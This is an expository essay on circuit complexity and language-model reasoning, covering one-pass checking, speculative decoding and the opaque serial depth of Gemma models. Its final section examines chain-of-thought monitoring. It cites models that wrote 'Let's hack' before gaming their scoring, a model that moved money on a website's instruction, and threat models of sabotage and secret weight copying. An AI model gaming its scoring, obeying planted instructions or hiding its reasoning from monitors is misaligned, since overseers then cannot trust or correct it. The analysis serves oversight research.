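The corollary also requires that checking a task take about as long as doing it. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in the 1970s that this is false for matrix multiplication.

Suppose someone gives us three n × n matrices, A, B and C, and says that C is the product AB. To check this with Freivalds' method, we choose a random column r of n zeros and ones, multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare this with C times r. Multiplying a matrix by a column takes n² multiplications, so the whole check takes 3n², without multiplying A by B.

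If C is correct, A(Br) and Cr are always equal. If C is wrong, they differ at least half the time. To see why, let D = AB − C, the matrix of errors, and suppose that the entry in row i and column j is not zero. Entry i of Dr is then

Dᵢⱼrⱼ + (terms that do not involve rⱼ).

If the other entries of r are fixed, changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes this sum by Dᵢⱼ. At least one of the two values of rⱼ therefore makes the sum nonzero, which reveals the error.

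For example, multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives a matrix with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If someone writes 51 instead of 50, the test with r = (0, 1) compares (22, 50) with (22, 51) and finds the mistake. The test with r = (1, 0) misses it because it ignores the second column.

We can repeat Freivalds' test with fresh random columns, and each repetition at least halves the chance of missing an error. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the textbook method of multiplying takes a billion multiplications. Twenty rounds of the test take 60 million and have less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing an error.

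Volker Strassen found the first method of multiplying matrices faster than the textbook one in the late 1960s. In November 2026 an OpenAI model proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, as Scott Aaronson (2026) described in a blog post. Multiplying therefore takes about n^2.25 operations, while checking the product with Freivalds' test takes about n². Many theorists had believed that the best possible method would take barely more than n² operations, in which case the test would save little on very large matrices. The result proves that checking is easier than computing for one of the main examples in *Hallucination Stations*.

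### Short tours and shortest tours

The travelling-salesperson example is better, but whether it works depends on what the checker has to confirm. To check that a tour of 20 cities is shorter than 1,000 kilometres, we confirm that it visits every city once and add up 20 distances. A constant-depth circuit can do this. To check that the tour is the shortest, we have to show that no other tour is shorter, and knowing the proposed tour doesn't help much with that.

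Sikka and Sikka chose the harder question, and they are right that checking the answer may be infeasible. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method can check, for every possible set of distances, whether a tour is the shortest. By late November 2026 nobody had proved that P and NP differ, though Aaronson wrote that he felt a proof was not far off.

But the other tours can be ruled out without listing them. Michael Held and Richard Karp's 1962 method takes each group of cities and each city in it, and finds the shortest route that visits the whole group and ends at that city, using the results for smaller groups. This takes about n² · 2^n steps. For 20 cities that is about 420 million, or less than 1% of the operations that the small Llama model performs on its 17-token prompt. One pass therefore performs enough operations, though it might not be able to organise them in this way.

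How fast the difficulty must grow has also become less clear. Many claims that particular problems need exponential time relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that an OpenAI system disproved in October 2026. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the disproof doesn't imply that P equals NP. The disproof therefore doesn't make shortest tours easy to check.

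### A better argument, from depth

Circuit depth gives a more convincing reason to doubt some checks. A one-pass checker is a model that gives its verdict without writing any reasoning of its own. It reads a question and an answer with no working shown, and accepts the answer only if it is correct. In the cups example, the question is a list of instructions and the answer is one of the 120 possible rows.

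Because the checker uses one pass, some TC0 circuit gives the same verdicts. We can make 120 copies of that circuit and give all of them the same list, but a different proposed answer. The copies run in parallel and exactly one accepts. If V(x, a) is 1 when the checker accepts answer a to question x, then bit j of the correct answer is

OR of V(x, a) over all answers a whose bit j is 1.

The combined circuit is about 120 times as large as the original and only one gate deeper. Its depth still doesn't depend on the length of the list, so it solves the cups problem in constant depth. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no such circuit exists, so no one-pass checker of bare answers to this problem exists either.

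Yes-or-no questions don't require any copying. To find out whether a Boolean formula is true, we can propose the answer "true" and see whether the checker accepts it. A single copy is also enough to show that the cups are hard to check. Barrington's construction turns any NC1 circuit into a list that leaves the cups in the order 1 2 3 4 5 if the circuit outputs 0 and changes their order if it outputs 1. Even a checker that could judge only the answer "1 2 3 4 5" could therefore evaluate every circuit in NC1.

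This argument shows that checking an answer is as hard as solving the problem, to within a constant number of layers, when there are few possible answers and the checker sees only the question and a proposed answer. A grader that reads a question and a final answer and immediately outputs a score meets the second condition. The model that produced the answer may have written a thousand intermediate rows, which would give it far more serial computation than the grader has. The argument doesn't address the number of operations or assume that checking is generally as hard as solving.

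### Which checks the argument covers

"Few" here means the number of possible answers grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the question. Otherwise the combined circuit would be too large. When there are too many possible answers, we can sometimes use a smaller set of questions instead. A hundred cups can form about 10^158 possible rows, but a checker that works for a hundred cups must also work on lists that move only the first five, which can produce only 120 rows.

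The argument still applies to a checker that writes a sentence of fixed length and then decides, because a chain that short keeps it within TC0. It doesn't apply to a reasoning checker, which can write its own chain. Such a checker can track the cups row by row and compare its result with the proposed answer, but this requires solving the problem again.

The argument also does not rule out checkers that work only up to some length. A transformer with enough layers to track the cups through a particular list in one pass can check the final row too.

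An imperfect checker can still be useful. *Automation and Validation* (2025), a post on John D. Cook's blog, points out that an AI that is right 90% of the time can be very valuable if we can identify the other 10%. It recommends consistency checks, such as confirming that a transaction's inputs equal its outputs. These checks are often easy, but a wrong answer can pass them.

The cups allow a consistency check of this sort. Every rearrangement is even or odd, depending on the number of swaps it takes. The whole list is odd if it contains an odd number of odd instructions, and a circuit with majority gates can count those. For any list, 60 of the 119 wrong rows have the wrong parity. One pass can therefore reject about half of all random wrong answers, however long the list is, although trained transformers tend to do badly at parity.

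The other 59 wrong rows are much harder to reject. Under the usual assumptions, no one-pass checker can keep accepting the right row more often than these wrong ones by a fixed margin as random lists get longer. If one could, we could disguise any list and proposed answer many times with random extra moves, then use the share of copies the checker accepted to evaluate any circuit in NC1. If half the proposed answers are right and half are random wrong ones, the checker's accuracy therefore cannot stay above about 75% by any fixed amount.

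When there are too many possible answers to try, checking can be much easier than solving. The table compares them for inputs of unlimited size. For tasks with long answers, "finding" means producing any requested part of the answer in one pass.

| Task | Finding the answer in one pass | Checking a bare answer in one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two matrices | Possible | Possible |
| Evaluate a Boolean formula | Impossible if TC0 ≠ NC1 | Impossible if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
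| Name the final row of five cups | Impossible if TC0 ≠ NC1 | Impossible if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Solve a system of linear equations | Impossible if TC0 ≠ NC1 | Possible |
| Find a tour below a given length | Impossible if P ≠ NP | Possible |
| Find the shortest tour | Impossible if P ≠ NP | Impossible if P ≠ NP |

To check a solution to linear equations, we substitute the proposed values and see whether both sides of each equation agree. This takes only multiplication and addition, and we can check all the equations at once. Solving them is at least as hard as tracking the cups, because we can write the cups problem as a system of equations in which each row depends on the one before. The solution then lists every intermediate row, which makes it easy to check.

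## The view that written steps can be checked in one pass

A chain of thought for the cups problem can list every intermediate row, which makes the answer much easier to check. Without those rows, a transformer probably can't check the final row in one pass when the list is long. If the chain includes all of them, a constant-depth circuit can check the whole chain, even without majority gates.

### Three instructions and four rows

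Suppose the instructions are to swap the first two cups, move the last cup to the front, and reverse the first three. A model writes the rows 1 2 3 4 5, then 2 1 3 4 5, then 5 2 1 4 3, then 1 2 5 4 3. We check each step by applying the instruction to the model's previous row and comparing the result with its next row.

| Instruction | Row before | Correct next row | Row written | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
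| Swap the first two | 1 2 3 4 5 | 2 1 3 4 5 | 2 1 3 4 5 | Yes |
| Move the last to the front | 2 1 3 4 5 | 5 2 1 3 4 | 5 2 1 4 3 | No |
| Reverse the first three | 5 2 1 4 3 | 1 2 5 4 3 | 1 2 5 4 3 | Yes |

None of these comparisons needs the result of another, so a circuit can make all three at once. The last comparison starts from a wrong row but still gives a match, because the instruction does turn 5 2 1 4 3 into 1 2 5 4 3. An AND gate combines the three results and gives 0, so the checker rejects the chain. If every pair had matched and the first row was 1 2 3 4 5, the second row would have to be right, and so would every row after it.

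Each comparison involves one of 120 possible instructions and two of 120 possible rows. For each instruction and starting row, exactly one next row is correct, so there are 14,400 correct combinations. A circuit of depth three can implement a table of these combinations, and the AND gate that combines the results of all the comparisons brings the depth to four. A list of 1,000 instructions needs 1,000 copies of the table and a wider AND gate, but the depth is still four.

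The rows have to be found one at a time, because each depends on the one before it. Once they are written down, the circuit can look up all of them at once.

This shows that a shallow circuit can make the check, but not yet that a transformer can. One pass lies in TC0, which means that shallow circuits can compute whatever a transformer computes in one pass, but here we need the converse. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve every problem in TC0 if enough blank tokens follow the input. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that models with constant precision can solve every problem in AC0 in the same way, as long as each position has enough memory to store the index of another position. So for any check in these classes, some choice of weights lets a padded transformer make it in one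 pass, though training may not find those weights.

For parity, the contrast between solving and checking doesn't depend on any conjecture. No AC0 circuit family can compute parity, so a constant-precision transformer can't decide it in one pass on inputs of every length. But if someone writes the running parities 1 1 0 1 under the bits 1 0 1 1, an AC0 circuit can check in parallel that each running parity differs from the one before it exactly when the bit above it is 1.

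### From cups to any computation

The same method works for any computer program. A Turing machine's history is a list of its configurations, one per step, each giving the whole tape, the position of the head and the machine's internal state. The head changes only the symbol under it and moves at most one cell, so the contents of a cell after a step depend only on that cell and its two neighbours before the step. A checker can examine all these groups of cells in parallel, then confirm that the first configuration contains the right input and the last is an accepting one. A run of 1,000 steps that uses up to 1,000 cells has about a million groups to check, but the circuit is no deeper than for a run of ten steps.

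Beyersdorff, Datta and colleagues (2012) use this argument in *Verifying Proofs in Constant Depth* to show that AC0 checkers are enough for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. They describe the result as folklore. The proof given to the AC0 checker is the record of an ordinary program checking the solution. With no limit on the proof's length, constant depth is enough to check a proof of any statement that a computer could ever confirm.

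*Small Depth Proof Systems* (Krebs, Limaye and colleagues, 2013) does the same with circuits. The proof lists the value of every gate in a circuit, and the checker compares each value with the values of the gates that feed into it. The check stays shallow even when the circuit is very deep. In Li and colleagues' simulation, a transformer writes this kind of list, one gate value per token, so a shallow checker can verify the chains that they proved a transformer can write.

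Shortening a chain can make it harder to check. In Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation of a Turing machine, 1,000 steps take about 1,000 tokens instead of a million cells, because each token records only what changed. But the checker then has to add up the earlier movements to find the head's position, which takes a circuit that can count, as TC0 circuits can.

A short enough proof may also not exist. Krebs and colleagues consider tautologies, which are formulas that are true whatever values their variables take. If AC0 circuits could check proofs of polynomial length for all tautologies, NP would equal coNP, which few theorists expect. The same problem arises with shortest tours. Held and Karp's method, written out in full, would prove that a tour of 20 cities is the shortest, and each step would be easy to check, but the proof would be about 420 million tokens long even at one token per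 step.

### Still weaker checkers

Theorists have also asked whether checkers could be weaker than AC0. NC0 circuits have constant depth and gates with at most two inputs, so each output bit depends on a fixed number of input bits. Such a circuit can't check a long chain and output a single accept-or-reject bit, because that bit would ignore most of the lines. Beyersdorff and colleagues therefore use a different definition of a proof system, in which the circuit reads a proof and outputs the statement it proves. The circuit must output every true statement for some proof and never output a false one, whatever its input.

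The cups problem has an NC0 proof system in this sense. The true statements are the lists of instructions that return the cups to 1 2 3 4 5. A proof is a series of rows that starts and ends with 1 2 3 4 5, and for each neighbouring pair of rows, the circuit outputs the instruction that turns the first into the second. Any such series gives a list that returns the cups to 1 2 3 4 5, so the circuit cannot produce a false statement. An auditor who already has a list of 1,000 instructions must still compare it with the circuit's output. Each comparison is also local, and only combining the results requires a wide gate.

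A problem can be hard to solve and still have an NC0 proof system. One example is satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets every condition on a list, where each condition is about three of the variables. With ten variables there are 960 possible conditions, so a list can be written as 960 bits, each showing whether one condition is included. The proof is an assignment and a suggested list, and the circuit removes every condition that the assignment fails. The resulting list is always satisfiable, and each output bit depends on only four input bits.

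Some very easy problems have no such system. Beyersdorff and colleagues proved this for rows of bits that contain exactly one 1, and for rows in which most bits are 1. For rows with exactly one 1, they showed that the depth must grow at least in proportion to log log n, where n is the number of bits. For a million bits, log₂ log₂ n is only about 4.3. Krebs and colleagues later showed that depth of this order is enough for all problems that a machine with fixed memory can solve by reading the input once.

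Other problems in NP need logarithmic depth if gates have only two inputs. Krebs and colleagues give an argument by Srikanth Srinivasan that uses an error-correcting code, a set of strings in which any two differ in a large share of their places. If a circuit outputs only strings in the code, changing one bit of a proof must either leave the output unchanged or change a large share of it. But in a shallow circuit with two-input gates, some bit of the proof affects only a few output bits, so no such circuit can produce exactly the strings in the code. Shallow circuits therefore need wide gates for some problems. Attention gives a transformer something similar, since one position can draw on all the earlier ones.

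### Checking a deduction

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, apply this idea to logical deduction. They represent a deduction problem as a graph whose points are possible conclusions and whose arrows are valid inferences. A chain of reasoning is a path from the premise to the final conclusion. To check it, a circuit looks up each pair of neighbouring points on the path in the graph and combines the results with an AND. Feng and colleagues conclude that checking a path lies in TC0, whether the graph is in the prompt or the model has memorised it. The proof uses only these operations, so AC0 is enough when the graph is in the prompt.

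Finding a path is harder than checking one. Deciding whether a path exists in an ordinary graph is complete for NL, the class of problems that a machine with logarithmic memory can solve if it is allowed to guess. NL contains NC1, so if TC0 and NC1 differ, one pass can't solve the problem for graphs of every size. The same holds when there is nothing to guess. In the task that Ran-Milo and colleagues studied, each point has at most one outgoing link, and the only difficulty is that there are many links to follow.

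Threshold circuits of logarithmic depth can test for a path in an ordinary graph by the doubling method that Merrill and Sabharwal used for their log-depth transformers. Feng and colleagues therefore go too far when they add that such circuits probably can't find a path. In ordinary graphs, the gap between checking a path and finding one is between constant and logarithmic depth.

The gap is probably larger in what Feng and colleagues call and-or graphs, where a conclusion may need several premises at once and the search problem is as hard as any problem in P. Their theorem about checking covers only simple paths, and a deduction that combines several premises is not a path. But the theorem is easy to extend. If the chain is a list of conclusions, a checker can confirm, also in constant depth, that each one is either a starting fact or follows from premises on earlier lines. The premises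 must be on earlier lines because otherwise a chain could derive A from B and B from A, and each step would pass.

A more serious limitation is that real reasoning rarely comes with a graph of valid inferences. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens, too many for anyone to list the valid inferences between them, so a checker has to use some rule to work out whether each step is valid. With a formal rule, this can be as simple as comparing symbols, but a step such as "the remaining cases are similar" may take a great deal of work to check.

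A step's validity can also depend on much more than the line before it. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) includes the example "Suppose, for contradiction, that √2 = a/b". The lines that follow are valid only under this assumption, and a path of isolated conclusions doesn't record which assumptions still apply.

Balcan and colleagues define a verifier that receives the problem and the chain up to some step, and returns "yes" if that step follows legitimately from everything before it. To check a whole chain, we run the verifier on the first step, then on the first two, and so on, and the first "no" marks the error. Later outputs don't matter, since it's unclear whether a step that builds on a mistake should count as correct. The definition describes these runs in order, but none of them uses another's output, so they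 can all happen at the same time. A shallow circuit can therefore check the whole chain if one can check a single step in its context.

### Whether the model would have written it

Another one-pass check needs no rules of inference. It tests whether a particular model would have written the chain. If the model always picks the most likely next token, each token in its chain is a shallow function of the text before it, computed in one pass. To check a finished chain, we compute this function at every position, compare each result with the token there, and combine the comparisons with an AND.

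A decoder can do nearly all of this checking in a single pass. The last layer's vector at each position gives the model's prediction for the next token. Later text doesn't change that vector, because each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. An 80-layer model goes through 80,000 layers in sequence to write 1,000 tokens, but only 80 to process the finished text.

Confirming that a given transformer would have written a given chain is in TC0, however hard the problem the chain solves. This holds even though transformers with chains of polynomial length can solve every problem in P.

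Speculative decoding uses this fact to generate text faster. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model scores all of them in one pass. If the large model always picks its most likely token, *Speculative Decoding* (2022) keeps the drafted tokens before the first one that differs from the large model's choice and discards the rest. The final text is exactly what the large model would have written alone.

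*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) extended the method to models that choose tokens at random. If the large model gives a drafted token probability p and the small model gives it probability q, the system keeps the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. When it rejects a token, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the small model chose too rarely. Suppose the large model would answer "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, while the small model answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%. The system keeps three-quarters of the drafted "yes" answers, which is 60% of all cases, and changes the rest to "no", so the final answers match the large model's 60% and 40%.

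In one example, the system produced a sentence of 38 tokens with only nine passes of the larger model. On a model with 11 billion parameters, the method made generation two to three times as fast. If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability α, independently of the others, and the small model drafts γ tokens at a time, each pass of the large model yields on average

(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

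tokens. With α = 0.8 and γ = 5, this is about 3.7. The method does more arithmetic in total, since it wastes the work on rejected tokens, but it does more of it in parallel.

An auditor can use the same kind of pass to test whether a company ran the model it promised. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this that also works when tokens are chosen at random. Many systems choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. An auditor who knows the seed that generated the random numbers can predict the choice as well as if no random numbers had been added. In the paper's experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

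The rest differ because of rounding. Computers get slightly different sums when they add the same numbers in a different order, and the order can depend on how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a model that always picked its most likely token produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs on the same prompt. Rerunning the model is therefore a poor check, since one changed token can change the rest of the text. The one-pass check avoids this because it predicts each token from the text that the company delivered. The auditor then measures how far each delivered token fell short of the predicted one and averages over many tokens. With 300 tokens, this separated a model almost perfectly from a copy with four-bit weights.

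### Why agreement is not truth

Showing that a model would have written a chain doesn't show that the chain is correct. If a model's most likely continuation of the cups solution is the wrong row 5 2 1 4 3, it will make the same prediction when it rereads the text. Apart from rounding differences, a model that always picks its most likely token will predict everything it wrote, including its mistakes. Matching predictions guarantee a correct chain only if the model never makes an error on the problem, as in the theoretical constructions.

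Correct text can also fail the test. *SelfJudge* (2025) gives the example of a model that rejects "It's a strong instrument" because it would have written "It is a strong instrument". In *Judge Decoding* (2025), Bachmann, Anagnostidis and colleagues had GPT-4o answer questions and counted how many tokens of its answers Llama-405B, a large open model, would accept before the first mismatch. The average was only about two, although the answers were generally good. Llama-405B also rejected many tokens in human-written summaries of Wikipedia articles. When Llama-405B drafted for a much smaller model, the smaller model accepted slightly fewer tokens than Llama-405B did in the usual arrangement, even though the drafts were better.

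Agreement with a different model carries some information about correctness. Feng and colleagues' experiments rely on this agreement instead of the path check from their theorem. The verifier scores each answer by summing the log probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens, then picks the highest-scoring one. The most helpful verifier for choosing among a model's answers was usually a different model, as we would expect if models make different mistakes.

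Bachmann and colleagues found that a single pass also provides more direct evidence of errors. When they made Llama-405B start an answer with "The capital of France is Berlin", it went on to write that it was joking and that the capital was Paris. The agreement test uses only the model's predictions before it reads a token, so it misses any evidence that appears once the model has read it. The researchers therefore trained a simple classifier on the vectors at the tokens themselves, using 500 questions with a correct and a wrong answer to each. Using this classifier to accept or reject tokens let a small model draft much longer passages for Llama-405B and made text generation about nine times as fast, with little loss of quality on standard tests. Vectors from the early layers worked clearly worse than those from later ones.

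### What a one-pass check of steps requires

The guarantee for the cups holds only if the model writes every row. If it writes only every hundredth row, each comparison is a smaller version of the original problem, and the depth of the check depends on how many rows the model skips at a time.

The checker also needs a fixed rule for deciding whether a step is valid. The cups have one, as do formal proofs, but for reasoning in ordinary language somebody usually has to train a verifier on examples. Balcan and colleagues proved that if one of |H| candidate verifiers is perfect, then

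(1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

labelled chains are enough to find one with an error rate of at most ε, except with probability δ. For a million candidates and 1% for both ε and δ, this is about 1,800 chains. The guarantee covers only chains like those in the training data. A model that keeps rewriting a rejected step until the verifier accepts it may produce chains of a different kind. A verifier that never accepts a faulty chain would solve this problem, but learning one can take far more data. If the training data contain only one correct solution to each problem, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to |H| itself, so a million candidates could require on the order of a million examples.

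Finally, the checker needs the original input as well as the chain. Suppose the instructions for the cups are in a file, and the model miscopies the seventh one into its chain. If every row follows from the copied list, a checker that reads only the chain will accept it. A checker that also has the file can compare the two lists in the same pass.

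## The view that limited depth helps an outside auditor

A model that writes a chain of thought has the same depth limit as a model that checks it, which may help an outside auditor. If a plan takes more sequential steps than fit into one pass, the model has to write part of the plan down, where the auditor can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument.

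### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Attention can carry information from one position to a later one, but each move also takes it up a layer. In an 80-layer model, a result that first appears at layer 40 can therefore affect only layers 41 to 80, however many tokens follow, unless the model writes it in its output. Any computation that runs through more than 80 layers in sequence must pass through written tokens.

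Korbak and colleagues therefore describe the chain as the model's working memory. They claim that a transformer must use the chain this way if a task is hard enough, which follows from the architecture if "hard" means that the task needs many sequential steps. They also claim that people can, by default, understand the chain. This second claim depends on training, because models first learn to predict text written by people and so tend to use words as people do.

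The argument matters for safety because the most serious harms probably take a lot of planning. Korbak and colleagues cite sabotage and a model secretly copying its weights to another computer as examples. Developers also usually reward reasoning models for their answers, not their chains of thought, so a chain may reveal intentions that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers.

Models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in how their work was scored, or explained that they were transferring money because a website had told them to. Monitoring can catch such cases, but the habit may disappear with further training. A depth limit is more dependable, because training can't remove it without changing the architecture. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of monitoring's success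 so far comes from habit and how much from necessity. They also note that some dangerous acts may need little reasoning, and that fewer tasks will require text as models learn to do more in a single pass.

An auditor therefore needs to know how much a particular model can compute between one written token and the next. The TC0 bound doesn't give that amount, and on some tasks, such as tracking the cups, an 80-layer model could in principle compute a great deal.

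### Measuring the work between readable tokens

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure based on circuit depth rather than the number of layers. Counting layers would be simplest, but it's unclear what counts as a layer. Some layers contain several operations in sequence, and a new architecture may not have layers in the usual sense.

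Their circuits carry numbers instead of bits, all with the same fixed precision. A gate can add or multiply two numbers or take the larger of them, or it can apply a simple function to a single number. If f is the function that a network computes, its depth is

Depth(f) = the smallest possible value, over all circuits that compute f, of the length of the circuit's longest path.

The number of gates in each circuit can be at most polynomial in the number of network parameters. Without this restriction, a huge lookup table could compute anything at low depth.

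The next step is to mark the values that people can read, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation between readable values, when each stretch of computation is arranged to be as shallow as possible. Writing 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 copies of the network, each feeding its output to the later ones. Because every connection between copies goes through a token, the opaque serial depth is only that of a single copy run on the longest input.

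Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate this depth by tracing the computation backwards from each readable value, stopping when they reach another readable value. At every operation, they add the operation's own depth to the largest depth among its inputs. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, because the numbers can be added in pairs, and then the sums in pairs, as in the circuit for parity.

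Their worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output:

- Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and then replaces a negative result with zero, for a depth of 2.
- Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds them (2 steps) and replaces a negative sum with zero (1 step), for a depth of 4.
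- The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds them, for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. With eight units in each hidden layer, the sums would take three steps instead of two, and the total would rise to 11. Adding two more hidden layers of four units would instead raise it to 17. As with Boolean circuits, widening the layers adds much less depth than adding more of them.

### The Gemma figures

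Brown-Cohen and colleagues then calculated the opaque serial depth of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, both by hand and with a program that applies the same procedure to a model's code.

| Model | Layers | Depth by hand | Depth per layer | Depth by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 173 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 183 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 182 | 11,268 |
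| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 188 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep, and most of the difference in depth comes from the number of layers. The length of the text hardly affects depth. The smallest model has a depth of 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds eight steps. Only four of its 26 layers attend to the whole text, while the others attend to the last 512 tokens.

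All these figures are upper bounds. Depth is defined by the shallowest circuit that computes the function, and searching all possible circuits is impractical. But any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound, and the network itself can easily be written as one. The program's figures are about 28% higher because it misses some savings. For example, when a network computes a sum and then adds a constant, the program counts the last addition separately, although it could fit into the tree of additions at no extra depth.

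The true depth could be much lower. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, recalculated the depth of Gemma 3 1B using more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and putting some operations in parallel that the earlier calculation had put in sequence. They found a depth of at most 73 for each short-range layer and 79 for each layer that attends to the whole text. The total for all 26 layers is at most 1,922, compared with 4,442 in the earlier calculation. Because the results depend heavily on the rules used, comparing two models' depths means little unless both were calculated under the same rules.

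A ceiling on depth is safe for an auditor to use because it can't understate how much the model could do without writing. Showing that a given task exceeds the ceiling would also require a lower bound on the depth the task needs, and nobody has proved for any problem in P that the necessary depth grows faster than the logarithm of the input's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under a widely believed conjecture, circuits of logarithmic depth can't solve the general problem of planning when actions have uncertain results. This makes it plausible that long plans have to appear in text, but it doesn't establish how long a plan must be before a model with a depth of 11,662 has to write it down.

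### Do mixtures of experts have less depth?

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many feed-forward networks instead of one and each token uses only a few of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran their program on a model of this type that uses 11 billion parameters per token. The result was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and they concluded that mixtures of experts probably have less depth than ordinary "dense" models.

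Most of this difference comes from the number of layers, not the use of experts. The mixture model has 28 layers, while Gemma 3 12B has 48. Scaling Gemma's figure down to 28 layers gives 6,573, which accounts for about two-thirds of the gap. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also evaluated the mixture model on 512 tokens and Gemma on 128,000, but by their formula, using 512 tokens would lower Gemma's depth by only 128. Some of the gap may also arise because Gemma 3 rescales its vectors more often than a basic transformer does, which adds about 50 steps per layer by the hand calculation.

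Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, found the opposite when they used the same program on Gemma 4. It gave a depth of 21,235 for a mixture of experts with 26 billion parameters, but 13,750 for a dense model with 31 billion. This comparison is also misleading, because the program counts sorting as depth, even though the sorting is only for efficiency and doesn't change the model's output. The code sorts tokens by expert so that each expert can process its tokens together, and then puts them back in order.

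The experts in a layer of a mixture-of-experts model run in parallel, so they probably don't change the depth much. They could lower it indirectly if developers use them to add parameters without adding layers.

### Designs that bypass the text

Changes to the architecture can matter far more. The table shows how opaque serial depth grows for several designs, ignoring constant factors. L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the size of each vector and K the number of times the model repeats a pass.

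| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer with a written chain | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D |
| Latent chain of K steps | K · L(log T + log D) |
| Text diffusion in K steps, with readable drafts | L(log T + log D) |
| Text diffusion in K steps, with unreadable drafts | K · L(log T + log D) |
| Unreadable memory that persists between queries | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

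A recurrent network passes a vector from each token to the next within the same layer. Information can therefore move along the text without moving up a layer, and a path can include up to T such moves plus L moves between layers. The bound is a sum because no move goes back down. Some recurrent designs have much less depth. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of Mamba, which normally processes tokens one after another. A mathematically equivalent method does most of the computation in parallel, so Mamba's depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's.

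In a latent chain, the model feeds the last layer's vector straight back into the first layer instead of writing a token. Researchers at Meta built such a model, called COCONUT. Each latent step adds the depth of a full pass, so a model the size of Gemma 3 27B that took 1,000 latent steps could have a depth of more than 11 million. A model with an unreadable memory could reach even greater depth by storing the result of one long computation and continuing from it when the next query arrives.

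Looped transformers are a milder case. They run the same layers several times before each token, so running them twice doubles the depth. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, going from 32 layers to 64 raises the number of cup instructions that one pass can handle from about 107 to about 27,500, because the instructions can be merged in pairs. On a task without such a shortcut, doubling the layers only about doubles the number of steps a model can take before it has to write a token.

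The calculated depth of a text diffusion model can depend heavily on which values count as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes on a draft of the text and, for each position, a vector that blends the candidate tokens. Engels and colleagues calculated a depth of 608,016 if people can't read these intermediate states and 23,571 if they can. For Gemma 4, the model DiffusionGemma is based on, the same program gives 21,235.

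To find out which figure was more realistic, they removed from each vector every token that the model gave a probability below 3%. This didn't reduce the model's scores on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Even in the earliest revisions, more than 85% of the remaining tokens were the same as, or similar to, tokens that ended up at or near that position in the final text. Monitors that read the model's output also did about as well as they did with Gemma 4.

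But one of their examples shows that a model's calculation can depend on a digit that a reader of the final text doesn't see. They asked the model to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to replace the last digit of a number with the word "Gold" if that digit was 3. In some runs, the model first wrote the 3, used it to work out the following terms, and then replaced it.

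Sheffield and colleagues use a stricter rule for what counts as readable. The model must have learned to produce the output by imitating material people can understand, and its developers must not have added new kinds of output or retrained it to use the tokens as a code for some other type of data. By this rule, DiffusionGemma's vectors are unreadable and its depth is high. Averages of several tokens are also unreadable, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues would accept them.

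By the stricter measure, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and the figures have grown slowly in recent years. Less is known about the leading commercial models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Yet OpenAI found in tests that Astra's chains of thought are substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may be part of the reason, since the models just before Astra could have been shallower than GPT-4, but they say the cause is unclear.

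The depth measure can't settle whether limited depth helps an outside auditor, because it deliberately ignores whether a model's reasoning chains make sense. A chain that drifts into gibberish during reinforcement learning still counts as readable text. Developers can therefore calculate a model's depth before they train it, but a model with low depth can still have a chain that nobody understands.

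### Wrong steps and right answers

The depth argument shows that information has to pass through the tokens, but an auditor also needs to be able to read that information. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes the tokens from the text a person reads in them. The tokens store the state of a computation between passes, and their meaning in English might not describe that state.

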